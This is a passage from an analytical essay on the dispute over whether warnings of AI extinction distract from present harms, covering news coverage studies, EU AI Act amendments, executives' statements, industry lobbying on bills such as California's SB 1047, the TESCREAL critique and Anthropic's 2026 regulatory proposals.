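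Better data on news coverage are now available. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of them, societal risks such as job losses and political deception in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and breaches of privacy in 32.9%. Existential risks received the most coverage in Europe and the Middle East, but even in Europe their share was only 9%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) likewise reports that the press gives more attention to tangible societal harms than the research literature does.

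A subject that appears in one article in fourteen can't have pushed much else out of the news over those three years. It may still have done so for a few weeks in spring 2023, but Allaham and colleagues could have missed this because they pool the whole period and don't compare coverage before and after the warnings. They also used a language model to sort the articles, and they couldn't include most of the articles they wanted because of paywalls and dead links.

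### Summits and laws

The critics' case is strongest when applied to governments. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, argue that discussions of AI governance suffer from a "visibility gap" between speculative risks and real consequences. They think a narrow, technical idea of safety dominated two international efforts of 2023, the AI Safety Summit in Britain and the G7's Hiroshima process, and made documented harms harder to see. Those harms fall hardest on marginalised communities, which also have little say in how governments regulate AI. This argument can hold even if voters care about discrimination as much as before, as long as officials put it last on their agenda.

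The summit's programme partly supports them. Three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction, and one with democracy, rights and fairness. The British organisers said that existing international and domestic processes were better suited to bias, misinformation and job losses. That is a reasonable way to plan a summit, but it helps the victims only if those other processes are effective.

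Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms they found into 14 categories, with bias and discrimination especially prominent. Their review shows that researchers had documented plenty of harm, but it did not measure the gap itself. Showing that extinction talk made those harms less visible to governments would require comparing agendas, speeches or staff time before and after spring 2023. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, contrast this review with the headline experiments and treat the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulation as an open question.

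Between June and November 2023, members of the US Congress introduced bipartisan bills on present harms, covering privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. Joy Buolamwini, who had warned that extinction talk diverts legislative attention, called Biden's executive order "quite comprehensive". These are limited evidence of legislative attention, because bills are easy to introduce and an executive order is not a law.

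The European Union is a harder test because it has since changed a law already in force. Its Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted in 2026, amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, the amendment bans systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. But it also postpones the duties for high-risk systems. Those for stand-alone systems move from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as lifts and toys now start in August 2028. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) lists employment, education, migration and biometrics among the areas affected, where ethics researchers have long looked for discrimination. Soares (2026), in *EU's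 AI Act delays let high-risk systems dodge oversight*, adds that some sensitive systems might escape the law permanently because it is not retroactive.

Extinction talk is not among the recorded reasons for this delay, although the delay looks like the neglect of present harms that the critics predicted. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, cites missing technical standards, late appointments of national authorities, and the wish to make European firms more competitive. It also surveys the views of industry, consumer groups, data protection authorities and academics, none of whom blame extinction talk. The head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, quoted in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), called the proposal "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech", an accusation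 about corporate interests that does not depend on whether anyone worried about extinction.

The ban itself counts against the distraction thesis. It was not in the Commission's proposal of November 2025. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) recounts the global outrage that followed over sexual images produced by Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. By March 2026, both the member states and two parliamentary committees had added a ban. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that rules requiring chatbots to identify themselves and companies to label deepfakes also took effect in August 2026. European lawmakers could evidently still act quickly on a present harm when it was shocking enough, though biased hiring software seldom causes that kind of scandal.

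A code of practice under the EU's AI Act comes closer to actually crowding out concern about present harms. It sets out which "systemic risks" developers of the most capable general-purpose models should assess. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from CDT, a digital rights group in Washington, objects that the drafters had moved discrimination and privacy to an optional list. CDT blames a narrow reading of the law, under which a systemic risk must arise from a model's advanced capabilities. Less capable models can also discriminate, so a rule written for the most powerful systems easily misses that harm.

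The drafters gave another reason, according to *EU's general purpose AI code*, a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. They thought businesses building on a model should answer for how their products affect people's rights. The final code was a compromise, but it still left fundamental rights off the main list. Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* attributes the downgrade to corporate pressure. Concern about catastrophe may have shaped the category from the start, but neither the drafters nor these critics give that explanation.

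### The effect of the distraction thesis itself

Researchers have studied Tegmark's side of the dispute far less. No study seems to have tested whether hearing that extinction talk is a distraction makes people less willing to support regulation. A simple experiment would be to show one group the argument from *Nature*'s editorial, show another group an unrelated article, and ask both about rules against catastrophic risks and rules against present harms. If support fell for both kinds of rules, Tegmark would have evidence that the quarrel serves the companies. If support for rules on present harms rose, the critics could say their argument had its intended effect.

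The headline experiments provide only indirect evidence about his theory. Park and Tegmark would expect the February increase in concern about immediate harms, but the later results don't confirm it. Their model also requires future victims to make sacrifices for current ones, and participants sacrificed nothing by rating a harm a fraction of a point higher. Hoes and Gilardi also don't give effect sizes for the reverse case, in which reading about present harms might make people take extinction less seriously.

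The separation between the two research communities is easier to measure. Roytburg and Miller found a real but modest gap in co-authorship data, and they stress how few people bridge it. The best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Removing the 100 best-connected authors eliminated these central links in both the real and the shuffled networks. Much of this fragility therefore comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general, with a few prolific people connecting everyone else.

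Roytburg and Miller's sample contains 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety, so safety research had not displaced ethics at the conferences they studied. They suggest that the divide stems from complaints that extinction risk distracts from present harms and that ethicists' recommendations are too vague for engineers to use. They test neither explanation, and because they pool papers from 2020 to 2025, their results don't show whether the two groups moved further apart after the public quarrel began in 2023.

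## What AI companies say and lobby for

Tegmark's critics think AI companies gain from talk of extinction, while Tegmark thinks they gain when people ignore the danger. Executives would have reason to promote the danger if the critics are right, and to play it down if Tegmark is right. In practice, some executives promote it and others play it down.

### Executives who warn and executives who scoff

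The journalist Garrison Lovely compiled technology executives' statements about AI extinction risk up to the end of 2024. The heads of the largest companies mostly dismissed the risk. An interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea "overhyped". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving fast, although he had conceded in February that runaway AI would be "a real problem". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, told the *New Yorker* that he had never worried about the technology.

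Meta's leaders went furthest in dismissing concerns about extreme risk. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025), an assessment by Tegmark's own organisation, quotes Yann LeCun calling such concerns "complete B.S." and Nick Clegg calling the discussion a "moral panic". Lovely also quotes a passage from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* about a dinner in 2014 where Zuckerberg tried to persuade Elon Musk to stop his public warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg worried that politicians would come to see Facebook's rush into AI as dangerous. Metz's account is some of the best evidence for Tegmark's view of corporate interests, because it describes a motive and the dinner took place long before the quarrel of 2023.

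The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 extinction statement. In The Obsolete Newsletter, Lovely argues that if extinction talk served the big technology companies, more of their leaders would join in, but Musk was the only current one to say explicitly that AI poses an existential risk. That counts against an industry-wide conspiracy but is weaker evidence about young AI labs. Nvidia and Amazon sell chips and computing capacity to almost everyone, so they hardly need talk of extinction to promote AI, but a start-up asking investors for billions might.

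Sam Altman is the most likely example. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". His prediction of doom in Park and Tegmark's table of remarks comes from June of that year, and he added that "there'll be great companies". In January 2023 he described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us". That November he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and the only risk he named in a September 2024 essay was to jobs.

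One reader of Lovely's essay thought Altman seemed to have used fear to raise money, then dropped it once safety became expensive. Lovely largely accepted that this may have happened at least once, but guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015. Altman could have been sincere and still used the belief to help his business.

### What they lobbied for

Lobbying is a better test than statements, which take companies little effort to make. A company's position on the two kinds of rules would bear on the dispute as follows.

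| Company's position | For the critics | For Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Supports rules on catastrophic risk, opposes rules on present harms | Strong support: the company gains by steering lawmakers towards the future | Evidence against him: the company wants people to take extinction seriously |
| Opposes rules on catastrophic risk, supports rules on present harms | Evidence against them | Strong support: the company uses present harms as the diversion |
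| Opposes both | Extinction talk may be a cover, but the company doesn't want laws based on it | The two communities share an opponent, which may not need to divide them |
| Supports both | Little support | Little support |

The EU's AI Act, which lawmakers were negotiating in 2023, covered both present harms such as discrimination and general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* cites a finding by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, that industry accounted for two-thirds of the meetings members of the European Parliament held about AI that year. Meta sent policymakers 134 pages of suggested changes, and OpenAI lobbied to weaken the law. Lovely adds that Microsoft was influential in a failed attempt to exempt general-purpose models altogether. These companies belong mostly in the third row.

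In May 2023 the software firm Humanloop published a blog post summarising a conversation with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Humanloop reported that he wanted regulation of future models but thought it would be a big mistake to regulate existing ones. It took the post down at OpenAI's request. In November Altman said publicly that "current models are fine" and needed no heavy regulation, probably for another couple of generations. If companies want regulation of future models but not current ones, critics could be right both that companies want regulation and that they fear it.

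California's SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, tested that reading. It covered models larger than nearly all those then on the market, so a company that wanted rules only for the future could have supported it. Lovely names OpenAI, Google and Meta as opponents. The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement. Anthropic first asked for a weaker bill, then told Newsom in an August letter that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei explains that the company was cautious earlier because nobody in 2023 and 2024 knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so early laws might have created pointless paperwork.

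The opposition to SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies talk about extinction to win rules that shut out smaller rivals. It fits better with *Nature*'s suspicion that they do so to avoid regulation, because an executive can call for rules in general while opposing each specific proposal. It also fits the simpler explanation that companies dislike being regulated, whatever they have said about extinction.

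Rules on present harms had other opponents. Transformer reports that the personnel software company Workday and trade associations including the US Chamber of Commerce were closely involved in shaping state laws, and that the Consumer Technology Association appeared to have led the campaign that defeated Connecticut's AI bill in 2024. That bill dealt largely with discrimination by automated systems. Its opponents did not need to invoke extinction risk to defeat it, and neither did those who delayed the EU's high-risk rules.

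In 2025 the US Senate considered barring states from passing AI laws for ten years. This would have blocked laws on biased hiring as well as laws on catastrophic risks, so people worried about either had reason to oppose it. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei also opposed it, arguing that AI would change too much in ten years, and called for a national transparency standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

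Transformer, written by a member of the safety community, draws the same conclusion from the lobbying as Tegmark does. It counts thirty Meta lobbyists working on AI, and its writer suspects that Clegg contrasted "speculative future risks" with "current problems" because infighting among critics helps to stop any regulation. The suspicion is reasonable, since Clegg gave the labelling of AI-generated content as an example of a current problem while his company was trying to rewrite a law that regulated it. But the lobbying figures also weaken the theory, because a company with thirty lobbyists can directly oppose rules on both future risks and current problems, and would probably do so even if its critics were united.

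### Benefits, money and ideology

The critics can reply that a company that opposes a bill can still profit in other ways. Bristow and colleagues list several, including some that other critics also mention: publicity, investment and red tape that smaller competitors can't afford. They add that extinction talk makes the work sound important, which helps with recruitment, and gives executives influence over frightened officials who think only the companies can help them. It also lets companies appear to want regulation while they avoid questions about copyright, surveillance and pay. News organisations gain too, since alarming stories attract readers. Academics and campaigners can therefore serve corporate interests without meaning to.

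The listed mechanisms are plausible, but Bristow and colleagues don't measure any of them. The lobbying record casts the least doubt on the benefits in recruitment and investment, because a company could gain both while opposing SB 1047.

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer a different explanation, that the people who build AI and the people who warn about it share an ideology. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, for a race to build harmful systems. She and Torres later coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises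 their argument that the drive to build human-level AI has roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that its supporters use the language of safety to evade accountability. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, explains that a company that describes its project as a safety problem can call itself an "AI safety" organisation while it sells unsafe products and accumulates power.

In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that "doomers" and "accelerationists" want the same utopia of immortality and space colonies and differ mainly over how likely AI is to kill everyone first. Torres places Tegmark's institute between the two camps. Jaan Tallinn, one of its co-founders, invested early in DeepMind, and much of the institute's money came from the cryptocurrency millionaire Vitalik Buterin. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial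 General Intelligence?*, Gebru says that Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists.

Money from the same movement also reached Washington. Bordelon (2023) reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by a co-founder of Facebook, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Müller and Spielkamp say in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions* that one of them worked for Martin Heinrich, later one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. Such fellows could draw policymakers' attention to extinction risk and away from other issues even if surveys found no such effect on the public, but a fellow's presence in a senator's office doesn't show that the senator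 neglected anything else.

The ideological account explains why people like Altman warned about superhuman AI before they had anything to sell, which simple cynicism can't. It also makes Tegmark look less like an outsider. But it is a poor guide to what his institute wants, because the pause the institute called for in 2023 would have hurt anyone with money in an AI laboratory. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, doubts that we can learn anything from the TESCREAL label about the people it covers. Many effective altruists mainly want to help the poor, and people can fear losing control of AI without wanting to live forever.

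The most direct accusation comes from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies advertise enormous future dangers so that current ones look small. He contrasts this with the strategy of the cigarette executives who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research, which other industries copied. He points out that official documents on AI risk from Washington in 2016 and Brussels in 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

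Von der Leyen's speech is a good example of what the critics fear, but the rest of their case is weaker. Kayser-Bril attributes both of 2023's open letters to executives, but two non-profits published them, one of them Tegmark's own. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign the pause letter. The AI Act also imposes duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which counts against the claim that distraction was the industry's most successful strategy. And Zuckerberg, Bezos and Huang dismissed warnings about extinction, much as cigarette executives dismissed warnings about cancer.

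Müller and Spielkamp, also at AlgorithmWatch, make a subtler argument. They take long-term risks seriously but think companies find them convenient, because either AI stays under control and profits continue, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter. This is true of extinction itself, but laws to prevent extinction can delay or forbid a product. The companies that fought SB 1047 evidently thought such a law would hurt their business.

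### Tegmark divides his own side

In October 2025 Tegmark wrote that the safety community was divided between people who think superintelligence is inevitable and want their own company or country to build it first, safely, and people who think nobody should race to build it. People in both camps had signed the 2023 statement. His institute's new statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Tegmark said he had personally invited the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies to sign, and none did.

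Tegmark's findings roughly match what his critics had long said, that executives would endorse a warning as long as it required no sacrifice. The refusals to sign don't prove bad faith, because an executive who fears extinction might still think a ban unworkable or expect China to ignore it. Tegmark also warned against explaining the split by money alone, and mentioned an employee of a leading company who wanted to sign but feared for their career.

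The post is hard to reconcile with his case against disunity. In his model with Park, a movement facing a strong opponent should merge its parts, but in the post he was separating them. He could answer that the people racing to build superintelligence belong to the opponent, so expelling them would do the movement little harm and may win over people who distrusted it because of them. But he also wrote that this camp tends to prefer voluntary commitments to binding standards, and within a year one of its most prominent members was asking for binding standards.

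### Anthropic's bill and the charge of capture

Amodei became more cheerful in public as his company grew. In October 2023 he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%. A year later he disliked the question and said that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". In 2026 he changed direction again. Quartz (2026) describes a framework Anthropic published in June that would have Congress require independent testing of the most powerful models and let the government block dangerous ones. It covers the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development.

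That list omits discrimination and surveillance, as the critics would have predicted. Anthropic's proposals do give some attention to lost livelihoods. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the company also proposed wage insurance and a larger social safety net. Anthropic fits the first row of the table better than its rivals do, but only in part, because it supports rules on catastrophe but has not led a fight against rules on present harms.

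The charge of regulatory capture came from left and right. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wanted regulation but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Anthropic's draft of a federal bill leaked in October, and Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as on the defensive. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, objected to the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, predicting that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

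Sacks has a point if computing power is the only condition, because a well-funded start-up can afford to reach 10²⁵ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about seven million hours, which at $2 an hour costs roughly $14 million. But the June framework applied only to developers that also earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A bill with both conditions would exempt nearly every start-up and place its costs on Anthropic and its largest competitors, which is the opposite of what regulatory capture usually means.

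A milder kind of regulatory capture remains possible. Amodei pointed out in 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies voluntarily. A law that required only such policies would add little to what these companies already do, but would burden any large rival that had none. Independent tests and a government veto go well beyond requiring companies to publish policies.

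In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei asked for more, including evaluators inside the laboratories and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. He still opposed a general pause. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a cold reception outside Anthropic. Sacks, who opposes most AI regulation, called the plan "regulatory capture", so the critics' argument was now helping people who opposed regulation. Two years earlier, Lovely had noted that Ted Cruz and JD Vance had adopted versions of it, and that LeCun, then at Meta, was among its loudest promoters. This is better evidence for Tegmark than most of the executives' remarks he collected with Park, because an argument that began with critics of the industry was helping companies that wanted to avoid regulation.

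The same month, Tegmark joined an alliance of a kind he had not described. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement, published a new statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Tegmark signed, as did the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Their complaint resembles Gebru and Torres's objection to companies that call themselves safety organisations. The statement also makes it hard to treat people who warn of extinction as the companies' publicists. But it is a poor basis for a joint programme, because safety researchers who want stricter rules and accelerationists who want none could agree only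 about the company.

Campaign money is harder to trace. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety, passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to political committees. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving the group $20 million, so at least one AI company is openly paying for campaigns to regulate AI.

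### Benefit, intent and truth

Much of this debate fails to separate who benefits from talk of extinction, who intended that benefit, and whether the risk is real. Who benefits has varied by company and year. OpenAI probably gained attention and recruits from such talk in its early years, while Meta and Nvidia had more to gain from dismissing it. Data on what persuaded people to invest in or work for the labs would settle more of the debate than further quotations would.

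Proving intent requires different evidence, such as the record of the Plaza Hotel meeting. Nobody has produced an equivalent for AI that shows a plan to distract the public or divide the critics. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that executives noticed a story worked and repeated it than that they secretly agreed on it. Zuckerberg's dinner with Musk comes closest to showing intent, but Zuckerberg wanted silence about the danger, and Metz's account doesn't mention setting critics against each other.

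Neither answer bears on whether AI could cause human extinction. A company that sells burglar alarms gains from fear of burglary and may exaggerate the danger, but burglars still exist. Bristow and colleagues make a similar point about AI, reporting that some ethics researchers want the benefit to companies acknowledged "regardless of the validity of that concern". Executives' financial interests are as much a reason to discount Huang's reassurance as Altman's alarm. Lovely suggests listening instead to people who understand the technology and have no stake in it, such as Yoshua Bengio, who thinks the danger is real.
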